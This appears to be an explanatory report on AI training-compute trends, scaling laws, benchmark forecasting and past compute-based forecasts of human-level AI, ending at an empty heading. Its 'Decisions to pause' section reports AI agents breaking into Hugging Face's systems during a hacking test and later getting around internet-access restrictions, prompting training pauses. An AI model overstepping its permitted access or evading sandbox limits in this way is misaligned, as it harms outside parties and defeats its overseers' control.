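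Epoch AI wrote on its November 2026 dashboard that the trends in training compute, cost and power appear set to continue through 2030. The evidence from 2026 gives this view some support. Lenders were willing to finance Anthropic, and the largest data centre passed 1 GW ahead of schedule. Epoch AI also found that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and had reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, while OpenAI's was growing threefold. Existing supercomputers also had some spare capacity. From 2019 to 2025, the largest company-owned ones were about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required, according to Pilz and colleagues, though this leaves out the experiments that precede a run.

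Epoch AI was more pessimistic in its analysis of the developers' share, published six months before that dashboard. It called the growth in computing power behind leading AI unsustainable unless the world changes fundamentally soon. The two statements are compatible if the limits don't take effect until around 2030, but a forecaster who read only one would get a very different impression from a forecaster who read only the other.

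It is easier to argue that growth will eventually slow than to say when. Training compute has grown faster than the world's computing capacity because training runs have become longer and have used a larger share of the chips. Both have limits, and once developers reach them, training compute can grow only as fast as world capacity. The main way to avoid a slowdown is to build chips faster than the world does now, but spending already exceeds what the cloud companies' cash flow can easily support.

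If companies stopped increasing their spending, computing power would keep growing, but more slowly. They would still add chips every year, and the new chips would be better than the old ones. They could also keep improving their methods with the chips they had.

### Decisions to pause

Developers can also slow down deliberately, and in 2026 some did. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI later paused part of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. According to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026), the pause affected training meant for products and lasted two weeks, but its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026)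 that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI stopped training its latest models again in September, after further incidents in which agents got around restrictions on their internet access. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Epoch had tested a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by mid-November, but that doesn't establish when OpenAI trained it.

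These pauses were too short to change the long-run trend much. When training compute doubles every 5.2 months, a two-week delay sets growth back by less than a tenth of a doubling. A six-month halt would set it back by more than one doubling, and no trend line fitted to past models could predict such a halt, because it would depend on how a company or government judged the risk.

A pause in training doesn't stop the chip supply from growing. In the quarter of the first pauses, the Google chips that Broadcom shipped had twice the total computing power of those shipped the quarter before. A developer that resumes training after a few months may therefore have much more capacity than when it stopped, and could make up much of the lost growth with a larger run.

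## What more computing power does to errors and scores

Premise 3 of the forecast is that more computing power makes AI systems better at a predictable rate. The best evidence for it concerns loss, or prediction error. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. To calculate its loss, researchers take the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to each token that came next, average these logarithms and reverse the sign. A loss of 2 means that the model typically assigned a probability of e^(−2), or about 14%, to the token that came next.

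### A small power of compute

The first widely used formula comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that, when they balanced the size of the model against the length of training, the loss followed

L = (K / C)^0.050

where C is training compute and K is a constant from the fit. The relationship held while compute increased by eight orders of magnitude.

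According to this formula, doubling the compute multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.05), or 0.966, a cut of about 3.4%. Halving the loss takes 1/0.05 = 20 doublings, or about a million times as much compute. That would take more than 13 years if compute doubled every eight months, and almost nine years at the measured doubling time of 5.2 months. The result is sensitive to the exponent. Kaplan and colleagues had an exponent of 0.057 before they corrected for an inefficiency in their training runs, and that value would shorten the 13 years to under 12.

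These percentages apply to the whole loss because the formula has no floor. With enough compute, it would predict a loss close to zero, which is impossible because most sentences can continue in several ways. Kaplan and colleagues knew the trend had to level off. They also noticed that their recommended training runs added so little data as compute grew that a shortage of data would eventually keep the loss above the predicted value. They expected this to happen at around 10^4 petaflop/s-days (8.6 × 10^23 FLOP), give or take a factor of ten, and conjectured that language models might reach their best possible performance there. Grok 4 used nearly 600 times that much compute, and models have continued to improve.

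### A floor and two penalties

The current form of the law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and described the loss as

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the floor, the loss that even an ideal predictor would have. The second term is the penalty for a model of limited size, and the third is the penalty for limited data. Together these two penalties make up the reducible loss.

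Training compute, C, is about 6 × N × D, so a developer with a fixed budget must trade model size against data. If the developer splits the budget optimally, both penalties shrink in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)). Hoffmann and colleagues estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28, which gives an exponent of about 0.15. Each doubling of compute then removes about 10% of the reducible loss.

For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much data, while Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla rule increases each about 3.2 times. One reason for the difference was the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step and which developers lower gradually during training. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for lowering it in every run, so models that stopped early, after training on less data, looked worse than they would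 have with a schedule of the right length. Under the Chinchilla rule, data grows roughly in proportion to the square root of compute, which largely removes the predicted data shortage.

Hoffmann and colleagues' constants needed correcting too. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) repeated the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling*, using 240 of the data points, which they recovered from the colours in a published chart. They found that confidence intervals as narrow as the original ones would have required about 600,000 training runs. One of the original researchers later explained that the fitting program had stopped too early. In the new fit, the floor is 1.82 instead of 1.69, and the exponents are 0.35 for size and 0.37 for data.

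| Fit | What falls | Cut per doubling of compute | Doublings to halve it | Time at 8 months each | Time at 5.2 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | Whole loss | 3.4% | 20 | 13.3 years | 8.7 years |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Loss above the floor | 10% | 6.5 | 4.3 years | 2.8 years |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | Loss above the floor | 12% | 5.6 | 3.7 years | 2.4 years |

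The percentages in the later rows apply only to the part of the loss above the floor, so they do not mean that models improve faster than Kaplan and colleagues thought. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The corrected formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.97, of which only 0.16 is above the floor. Another doubling of compute would remove 12% of that 0.16, or less than 1% of the whole loss. Under this formula, no amount of compute could halve Chinchilla's whole loss.

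The two formulas roughly agree for small models. At about 10^20 FLOP, which is within the range Kaplan and colleagues studied, each doubling also cuts the whole loss by a little over 3% under the corrected formula. A formula without a floor could therefore fit their data well and still fail at larger scales.

*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports a similar weakness in the formula with a floor. The formula described Hoffmann and colleagues' data well when fitted to all of it, but when it was fitted only to smaller runs and used to predict larger ones, its errors grew with the gap in compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, treats scaling laws as local descriptions of data, whose slopes can differ from one setting to another. Scaling laws still support premise 3 better than any other evidence does, but only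 for loss, and most reliably for models not much larger than those already trained.

### From loss to test scores

Models with a small difference in loss can have a large difference in ability. DeepMind trained Chinchilla with about the same amount of compute as its earlier model, Gopher. Gopher had four times as many parameters but was trained on less than a quarter as much text. Their losses differ by only 1.3% according to the corrected formula, but Chinchilla answered 67.6% of MMLU questions correctly and Gopher 60.0%.

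In 2021, a group of 73 forecasters expected the best MMLU score to reach 63.4% by June 2023. Chinchilla passed that in March 2022 with no more training compute than Gopher. A forecast based on training compute alone would have given the two models the same score. Some of the gain may have come from other changes in how DeepMind trained Chinchilla, but those changes did not add compute either.

Even if a smooth formula predicts the loss, the score on a task can follow a very different curve. Suppose a question has exactly one right answer, k tokens long, and a model's average loss on those tokens is ℓ. The model then produces the whole answer with probability e^(−kℓ). The table shows this probability as the loss on these tokens keeps halving.

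| Loss per token of the answer | 5-token answers fully right | 20-token answers fully right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 14% | 0.03% |
| 0.2 | 37% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 61% | 14% |
| 0.05 | 78% | 37% |
| 0.025 | 88% | 61% |
| 0.0125 | 94% | 78% |

Both scores follow an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach 100%. The long answers reach each score two halvings of the loss later than the short ones. If the loss on the answers halved every 5.6 doublings of compute, as the reducible loss does in the corrected formula, that delay would be about 11 doublings, or about seven and a half years at eight months per doubling. The date when a model passes a test therefore depends heavily on what counts as passing, even if the loss falls smoothly.

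### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Researchers have called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones seem to acquire it suddenly. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps come from the choice of metric. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their claim that nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce apparent jumps, while linear or continuous ones show smooth, predictable changes. In the column for 20-token answers, for example, someone who tested only the first two models would see almost no ability, although the loss had halved between them.

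If Schaeffer and colleagues are right about every case, a forecaster could follow a smooth metric and calculate when the all-or-nothing score will rise. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) challenges this with results from partly trained models on MMLU and a similar test, C-Eval. The researchers replaced the usual right-or-wrong scoring with two continuous measures, including the probability that a model gave to the correct choice. All the measures began to improve noticeably only once the training loss had fallen below a certain value, so the scoring did not cause the jump in this case.

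The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also disputes the argument and lists French-English translation among the tasks with discontinuous improvement. It criticises a numerical test for emergence that Schaeffer and colleagues used. If four successively larger models scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the test would not classify the improvement as emergent, although most people would call the last step a jump.

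Chance can also affect a model's abilities. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained small models to add numbers, then tested them on longer numbers. Models that differed only in their random seed, which sets details such as the starting values of the parameters, fell into two groups, one much better than the other. The two groups remained when the researchers switched to a continuous measure of error. Two developers could therefore use the same method and compute and get models with different abilities, at least on small tasks like this one.

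Schaeffer and colleagues identified a source of misleading jumps, but the later experiments make it unlikely that it explains all of them. Even a jump that it does explain may matter in practice, because a user who needs a completely correct answer doesn't benefit much from a model that gets most of the tokens right.

### How well compute predicts scores

Recent studies disagree about whether researchers can predict scores. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) concludes that benchmark accuracy follows a simple law in training compute. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) points out that such laws usually need a straight-line relationship between the score and some transformation of the loss, and that this relationship is often absent.

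Part of the disagreement is about which tasks to include. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) covers 66 tasks and finds that some scores rise steadily with scale, others level off, and a few get worse. Even so, simple S-shaped formulas predicted accuracy with an average error of 3.56%. A neural network trained on the earlier progress of many models reduced the error to 1.99%. Predictions this accurate can be useful to a developer, but these errors are averages, and a forecast about one task needs the error for that task.

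How far a forecast extrapolates also matters. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) predicted how often a large model would solve problems, using only models trained with less compute. On the benchmark it examined, the forecasts were useful if some of those models had at least about a hundredth of the large model's compute. When all of them had less than that, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable. At the recent pace, training compute grows a hundredfold in about three years. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) reports success across a factor of 1,000 in compute, but its formula also requires the amount of relevant text each model receives with the question.

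These forecasts are all easier than the one in the slogan, because the researchers knew every model's compute, usually compared models trained in similar ways, and predicted a score on an existing test. Someone who forecasts from growth in computing power has to assume that future models will differ from today's mainly in size. But developers also change the training they do after pre-training, and *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that this training can shift scores substantially while pre-training compute stays the same.

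### Capability scores since 2023

Single benchmarks are a poor basis for a long trend because they saturate, meaning that scores can hardly rise once the leading models answer nearly every question correctly. Epoch AI introduced the ECI in October 2025 to address this. It draws on more than three dozen benchmarks, with at least four scores per model, so harder tests can keep measuring progress as easier ones saturate. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

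Epoch AI fitted straight lines to the scores of models that set a record on release. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, the record among models that did not reason at length rose by about 6 points a year. Among reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024, it has risen by 14 points a year. If the older line had continued until June 2026, the record would have been about 144. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month.

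The size of the acceleration depends on how one divides the models. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI put the change in April 2024, before reasoning models appeared, and found gains of 8 points a year before that month and 15 afterwards. In both analyses, progress became much faster.

Scores began rising faster, but on Epoch AI's figures training compute kept growing fivefold, or 2.3 doublings, a year. If compute explained the whole trend, each doubling would have added 2.6 points before reasoning models and 6 points after them, and a rate that more than doubles within two years is not much use for prediction.

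The mismatch is even larger for the best models. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI estimated that most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 had used less than three times its training compute. Fivefold growth a year would have increased training compute more than 50 times over that period. The models with the most compute followed the fivefold trend, but they often weren't the best.

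Epoch AI tested the acceleration on other measures in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). Separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models best predicted later results on the ECI, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as other models. A fourth measure, the programming test WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

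The three measures on which progress accelerated mostly cover mathematics and programming. A computer can check answers in both fields, which makes reinforcement learning easier. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without such a check. Translation is one such task, because a sentence usually has many acceptable translations.

### What GPT-5 shows about training compute

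GPT-5 is the clearest case of a better model that probably took less compute to train. It scored 12 points higher on the ECI than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released five months earlier. At the old rate of improvement, that gain would have taken about two years. Each earlier numbered generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much compute as the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern.

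OpenAI has not published how much compute it used to train GPT-4.5 or GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40% of the chips' peak speed, that would be between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP. Anson Ho estimates that GPT-5 used about a fifth of Grok 4's compute, which would be about 10^26 FLOP, just below this range. These estimates are rough, but they make it likely that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5.

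Epoch AI attributes this to improvements in the training OpenAI does after pre-training. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for everything after it. The methods behind reasoning models then made post-training much more effective. Epoch AI estimates that they let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its illustration, a model that would have cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to finish now costs $20 million to pre-train and the same $2 million to finish. The tenfold figure comes from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

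The comparison counts only the final training run, so it doesn't show that computing power had stopped mattering to OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, and much of that went on experiments. A larger model may also generate training text for a smaller one, and it is unclear whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger one.

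The new methods may also have provided a gain that developers cannot repeat. Developers could multiply the compute for training after pre-training many times over because it started so small. Epoch AI cites an estimate that it could grow tenfold every four months, which would take it from a hundredth of pre-training compute to the same amount in eight months. After that, tripling it would greatly increase the whole budget. For this reason, Epoch AI expected in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

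Inference compute is the other likely explanation for the faster trend, since reasoning models generate many more tokens before they answer. In July 2025 Alibaba released two versions of its Qwen3-235B model, one that reasons at length and one that answers directly. The reasoning version scored 144.8 on the ECI and the other 139.0. The gap of nearly six points is about a year's progress on the old trend, and model size can't explain it. But the two versions were also trained differently after pre-training, so the comparison doesn't isolate inference compute.

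Epoch AI has the same difficulty with the trend as a whole, because developers began to use more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more inference compute within the same few months. The timing suggests that these changes together caused the acceleration, but it doesn't show how much each contributed.

### When compute acts as a clock

The effect of compute is also hard to isolate in any historical trend. If compute doubles at a constant rate, its logarithm rises by the same amount each month, so a graph of scores against the logarithm of compute has the same shape as a graph of scores against time.

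Suppose scores depend both on compute and on everything else that improves over time:

score = a + b × log₂(C) + c × t

Here b is the points gained per doubling of compute, c is the points gained each month for other reasons, and t is time in months. If compute, C, doubles every T months, log₂(C) equals a constant plus t/T, so the score rises by b/T + c points a month. The historical trend determines only this sum, so any increase in b can be offset by a decrease in c.

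The table gives three explanations for the gain of 6 points a year before reasoning models. All three are based on compute growing fivefold a year. They fit the past equally well but give different forecasts if compute growth slows to one doubling a year.

| Points per doubling of compute | Points a year from everything else | Past trend | Trend if compute only doubles each year |
|---|---|---|---|
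| 2.6 | 0 | 6 points a year | 2.6 points a year |
| 1.3 | 3 | 6 points a year | 4.3 points a year |
| 0 | 6 | 6 points a year | 6 points a year |

Many other quantities have grown at a fairly steady rate over the same period, including the cost of training, the size of datasets and the efficiency of methods. Any of them could replace compute in the formula. A close fit between scores and compute is therefore weak evidence that compute caused the improvement. Real data are less regular than the formula, so they give a little more information about the cause, but newer models still tend to have higher training costs, larger datasets and more efficient methods as well as more compute.

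The assumed doubling time for compute can cancel out of a forecast of ECI scores. One forecaster might believe that compute doubles every eight months, and another that it doubles every 5.2 months. If both calculate the points per doubling from the past ECI trend, the first gets 4 and the second gets 2.6, so both predict 6 points a year. They have only extended the trend in scores. The doubling time affects their forecasts only if they get the points per doubling from another source, such as an experiment, or if they expect the growth of compute to change.

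### Comparisons that could separate the causes

The best way to isolate the effect of compute is to compare models within one family, as Ho, Denain and colleagues did with Llama. The current ECI data allow a rough version of this comparison, because Meta released three sizes of Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024. If Meta trained all three on the same amount of text, the compute used to train each one is proportional to its number of parameters.

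| Model | Parameters | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 8 billion | 115.4 | 104.2–121.4 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 70 billion | 125.5 | 120.1–127.3 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 405 billion | 129.0 | 124.7–130.8 |

Each doubling of compute added 3.2 points between the smallest and middle models, but only 1.4 between the middle and largest. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder models, released together in September 2024, also show diminishing returns. On the same assumption, each doubling added more than 9 points between the versions with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, but only 2.6 between those with 14 billion and 32 billion.

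So for the larger models in these families, each doubling of compute added roughly 1.4 to 2.6 points. If compute grew fivefold a year, it would add about 3 to 6 points a year. That could explain between half and all of the trend before reasoning models, but it would explain less than half of the 14 points a year since then, and even less if the record-holders' compute grew more slowly.

These estimates are rough. The intervals for the two larger Llama models overlap, so their true difference could be close to zero. Developers sometimes use a large model to help train smaller ones, which would make the gap between them too small. Neither family includes reasoning models, so the result may not apply to the newest systems.

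A better experiment would train small and large models with methods from several years. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* did something similar with methods and datasets, but mainly at a very small scale. Large changes in the supply of compute would also help. For example, if a chip shortage limited one developer's compute while its methods kept improving, its scores would show how much progress depends on additional compute.

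The leading companies can run such comparisons privately, but outsiders usually can't. Few recent closed models have estimates of training compute, and Epoch AI noted in a discussion of the index that closed developers put less effort into small models. The public evidence on how much a doubling of compute helps therefore comes mostly from open models, while the forecasts are usually about the closed models with the record scores.

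## Forecasts of AI made from computing power, and how they came out

Since the 1970s, forecasters have used computing power to predict when human-level AI will arrive, and some of their dates are now close enough to check. Such a forecast can be wrong about how fast hardware improves, how much computing power human-level AI needs, or whether a machine with that much power will reach human level. These errors can also cancel out, so a forecaster may get the date about right from wrong assumptions.

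### Matching the brain

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Moravec (1998) estimated the computing power needed to match the brain by starting with the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching a retina would take a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take 10^14 instructions a second.

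Moravec supported this number with an example from chess. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about a thirtieth of that power for choosing moves. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with only one-thirtieth efficiency. The example is weak support because nobody had independently measured that efficiency.

He argued that humanlike machines would make economic sense once their hardware cost about $1,000. Computer performance seemed to be doubling every 12 months, and he predicted that suitable computers would appear in the 2020s.

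Moravec's hardware date looks roughly right. Colossus cost about $35,000 per chip, including the rest of the hardware, and an H100 performs about 10^15 16-bit operations a second at its peak. That is about 3 × 10^13 operations a second per $1,000, a little under a third of Moravec's requirement. If performance per dollar keeps rising by 49% a year, $1,000 will buy the full amount in about 2028. This comparison overstates modern performance per dollar because Moravec's instructions handled longer numbers, but understates it by leaving out inflation since 1998.

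The growth rate he used was too high, though. Moravec writes in *Rise of the Robots* that Apple's iBook laptop, which cost $1,600, could carry out more than 500 million instructions a second. From Colossus to that laptop, released in 1999, the computing power that $1,000 buys doubled about every 19 months. A doubling every 12 months would have produced the machine with a brain's computing power by about 2018.

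Moravec expected the ability to arrive later than the hardware. In the same article, he predicted that robots would start to rival human intelligence by 2050. He also expected factories to train robots on supercomputers with perhaps 1,000 times the power of a robot's own computer. Such a supercomputer would have needed nearly seven years at full speed to train GPT-4. His figure of 10^14 is for a machine that runs a finished mind, so it gives little indication of how much computation is needed to train one.

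Estimates of the brain's computing power also vary widely. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls that his first estimate was 10^12 operations a second, and that people thought this horribly pessimistic because AI researchers' computers ran at only a million. The futurist Ray Kurzweil used 10^16, according to *On AI and Compute* (2019). At 19 months per doubling, going from 10^12 to 10^16 takes about 21 years.

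Kurzweil forecast human-level AI for 2029, so his prediction can't be judged yet. Ten H100s already reach 10^16 operations a second, so if the forecast turns out wrong, a shortage of hardware for running the AI would not be the reason.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, published a probability curve in 2009 for when human-level AI would arrive. According to AIgazine's *AGI Probability Forecast from 2009 Points to 2028 Timeline*, its most likely date was in the mid-2020s and its average was close to 2028. That forecast is also still open. In 2011, Legg predicted that a "proto-AGI", a rough first version of general AI, would exist by 2019. *The Scaling Exponent Hypothesis* suggests that DeepMind's Gato arguably fulfilled this prediction in 2022, or that GPT-2 fulfilled it in spirit in 2019. The prediction is loose enough that a supporter can nearly always find a system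 that fits it.

### Two replies to OpenAI's 2018 trend

OpenAI's finding that training compute doubled every three and a half months prompted two replies within a year. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, calculated how long anyone could afford that growth. Training compute was growing about tenfold a year, while the price of computing fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest project rose tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Starting from about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, the cost would reach $20 billion, roughly the research budget of Amazon or Google, in 3.5 to 4.5 years. It would reach $200 billion, or 1% of the United States' annual output, in 5 to 6 years. Much cheaper specialised chips might add 3 or 4 years.

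Carey presented these figures as upper limits, and the trend ended well before reaching them. By mid-2021, only three systems in the dataset behind *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021) had used more training compute than AlphaGo Zero, and the doubling time since 2012 had lengthened to 6.2 months. But cost had not forced developers to slow down. *The Colliding Exponentials of AI* (2020) estimates that GPT-3, one of the three, cost about $4.6 million to train, thousands of times less than Carey's limit for a company.

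Greg Brockman of OpenAI told a US congressional committee that he expected the trend to continue for five years, which Carey called a bold prediction. That would have meant a training run about 145,000 times the size of AlphaGo Zero's by 2023, whereas GPT-4's was about 130 times the size of AlphaGo Zero's.

Carey also estimated how much computing it would take to simulate a human brain for 18 years, from birth to adulthood. Using the median of the estimates that AI Impacts had collected, 10^18 operations a second, he got about 7 million petaflop/s-days, or 6 × 10^26 FLOP. The trend would have reached this by early 2022. Grok 4 came close to it in July 2025, three and a half years later.

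Reaching that amount did not settle whether AI had matched an adult, because Carey's comparison assumed a learning method as efficient as a person's, with similar data and built-in knowledge. Language models don't learn that way. A person reading five tokens a second without a break would need about 95,000 years to read the 15 trillion tokens used to train a major 2024 model.

The choice of brain estimate matters even more. The lowest in Carey's range gives only 200 petaflop/s-days for the 18 years, and AlphaGo Zero had already used nine times that. The highest gives 7 × 10^13. If computing power doubled every eight months, it would take another 25 years to get from the lowest figure to the highest.

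Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, drew a pessimistic conclusion from the same trend. If computing power had grown faster than people thought, each doubling had produced less progress than they thought. And if the growth was too expensive to continue, AI progress should slow fairly soon. He pointed out that in other fields, such as drug development, people usually treat a rapid rise in research spending as a bad sign.

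Growth in training compute slowed, as both men expected, but AI progress did not slow for long. Garfinkel was right that faster growth in compute, by itself, gives no reason to expect more progress. His prediction relied on OpenAI's assumption that compute was the main cause of progress. Better methods and a later recovery in compute growth kept AI improving.

Garfinkel allowed that one argument could use the trend to bring the date forward. A forecaster would have to estimate the computing power of a brain, show that developers would reach it before growth stopped, and show that reaching it was nearly enough. He doubted that anyone could make all three steps convincing.

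*On AI and Compute* argued in March 2019 that the lower estimates of the brain's computing power were the relevant ones, because they measure useful computation rather than the computation needed to simulate every cell. At Kurzweil's estimate of 10^16 FLOP per second, 18 years of brain activity comes to about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and the paper expected a project of that size within five years. GPT-4 used more than three times as much four years later, so the forecast of computing power was correct. The paper did not claim that this much computing power would be enough, and it expected AI researchers to be waiting for better methods by then.

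### A forecast with an eight-month doubling

*The Colliding Exponentials of AI* forecast that between 2020 and 2030 training budgets would grow 1,000 to 10,000 times and hardware would improve 8 to 13 times. Together these give 8,000 to 130,000 times as much training compute. The midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a doubling every eight months, the same rate as in the claim.

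Developers have increased training compute much faster, and by 2025 Grok 4 had used 1,600 times as much as GPT-3. If the compute used in the largest training run keeps growing fivefold a year, it will pass the top of the 2030 range in 2028.

The author also expected methods to become 100 to 1,000 times as efficient, and compared the combined gain with the writer Gwern Branwen's rough estimate that a model would need 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute to predict text as well as people do. If efficiency doubles every eight months, Grok 4 had about 300,000 times GPT-3's effective compute, and the largest run would have passed 2.2 million times in 2026 rather than near the end of the decade. But the forecast treats human-level text prediction as a sign of human-level language ability, which the author acknowledged was speculation. After readers' comments, the author also became less confident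 about the efficiency gains.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy was much more detailed. In a 2021 podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she defined transformative AI as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

Cotra estimated how much training compute such an AI might need by comparing it with several biological quantities, or anchors. Some anchors started from the human brain, with different assumptions about how far ahead the AI would have to plan. Another used all the computation in animals' nervous systems throughout evolution. She weighted the anchors, projected the growth of effective compute and calculated when it would reach the required amount. Her central estimate was the early 2050s.

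Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, examines why this date now looks late. Cotra's forecasts for spending and the price of computing were close to what happened. But she forecast that algorithmic efficiency would grow about 30% a year, whereas Epoch AI's figure is 200%, or a tripling. Because of this and a few smaller errors in the same direction, her model had effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year (doubling every six and a half months) instead of 10.7-fold (doubling every three and a half months).

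After ten years, efficiency that triples every year is more than 4,000 times as high as efficiency that grows by 30% a year. Cotra had based her figure mainly on OpenAI's AlexNet study, then lowered it because she thought progress would be slower on a broader task. She had warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

Alexander puts the distance from GPT-3 to the target at about 12 orders of magnitude. Covering it would take 22 years if computing power grew at a constant 3.6-fold a year, and less than 12 if it grew 10.7-fold. This simple check agrees fairly well with a recalculation by John Crox. When he put Epoch AI's figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 revision of Cotra's model, the date moved from 2043 to 2030.

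This diagnosis has two weaknesses. First, estimates of how fast efficiency grows vary enormously, so the assumption that it triples each year is uncertain. If it grew by only 1.6 times a year, as in the small-scale experiments on recipes and datasets, the same calculation would give about 16 years. Second, transformative AI hasn't arrived, so Astral Codex Ten calls Cotra's date 20 years too late by comparing it with what forecasters now believe. The evidence that the inputs were wrong is therefore stronger than the evidence that the date was wrong.

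*Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* argues that the method was unsound from the start. More than 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor came from nematodes, tiny worms whose nervous systems have no obvious bearing on how hard AI is to build. The critic thinks anyone who includes such a number probably doesn't understand the problem well enough to choose the others. Alexander had answered that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that using only the most plausible brain anchor hardly changes the result. His reply addresses how the extreme anchors affect the average, but it doesn't show that the brain anchor is correct.

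The critic also objected that reasoning models changed the relationship between training compute and ability. A commenter replied that longer reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't replace growth in training compute for most work.

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her forecast of transformative AI earlier, giving it a probability of 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by about 2040 and 60% by 2050. She had adopted a less demanding definition of "transformative", thought that training on short tasks might be enough, and had seen faster progress than she expected. The first two reasons, which concern the target and the compute required to reach it, moved the date without any change in how fast computing power was growing.

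### AI 2027

AI 2027 combined projections of computing power with measurements of AI ability. Its compute forecast assumed that chips would keep getting about 35% faster each year. Two versions of its timeline model gave central dates of 2027 and 2028 for an AI that programs better than the best human programmers, although one of the forecasters personally expected 2030. It is too early to tell whether any of these dates is right.

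In a later model, the group forecast when an Automated Coder would arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they used METR's time horizon to estimate how much effective compute this would take. This amount is C\* in the basic forecasting formula, and here it is estimated from the trend in AI ability instead of guessed from a brain. By mid-2026, the group's dates had become slightly earlier.

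This estimate improves on biological anchors because researchers can test it against new models every few months. But time horizons and effective compute have risen together, so the estimate could fail if compute growth slowed.

The table separates the three possible sources of error.

| Forecast | Growth rate | Amount needed | Link to ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Too fast (12 months assumed, about 19 observed) | Untested; his estimates rose 100-fold | Expected decades after the hardware |
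| Carey | Correct that the 3.5-month trend would end | Range of more than 10^11 | Depended on learning as efficiently as people |
| *The Colliding Exponentials of AI* | Too slow for training compute | Rough extrapolation from GPT-3 | Speculative |
| Cotra | Too slow, mainly for efficiency | Untested | Assumed once effective compute was sufficient |
| AI 2027 | Too early to judge | Inferred from time horizons | Assumes that longer tasks lead to the Automated Coder |

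Only the forecast growth rates have had a real test, and some were too high while others were too low. Nobody can check the estimates of how much computing power the AI would need until someone builds it, and even then the developer might have used far more than necessary.

### Extrapolating ability itself

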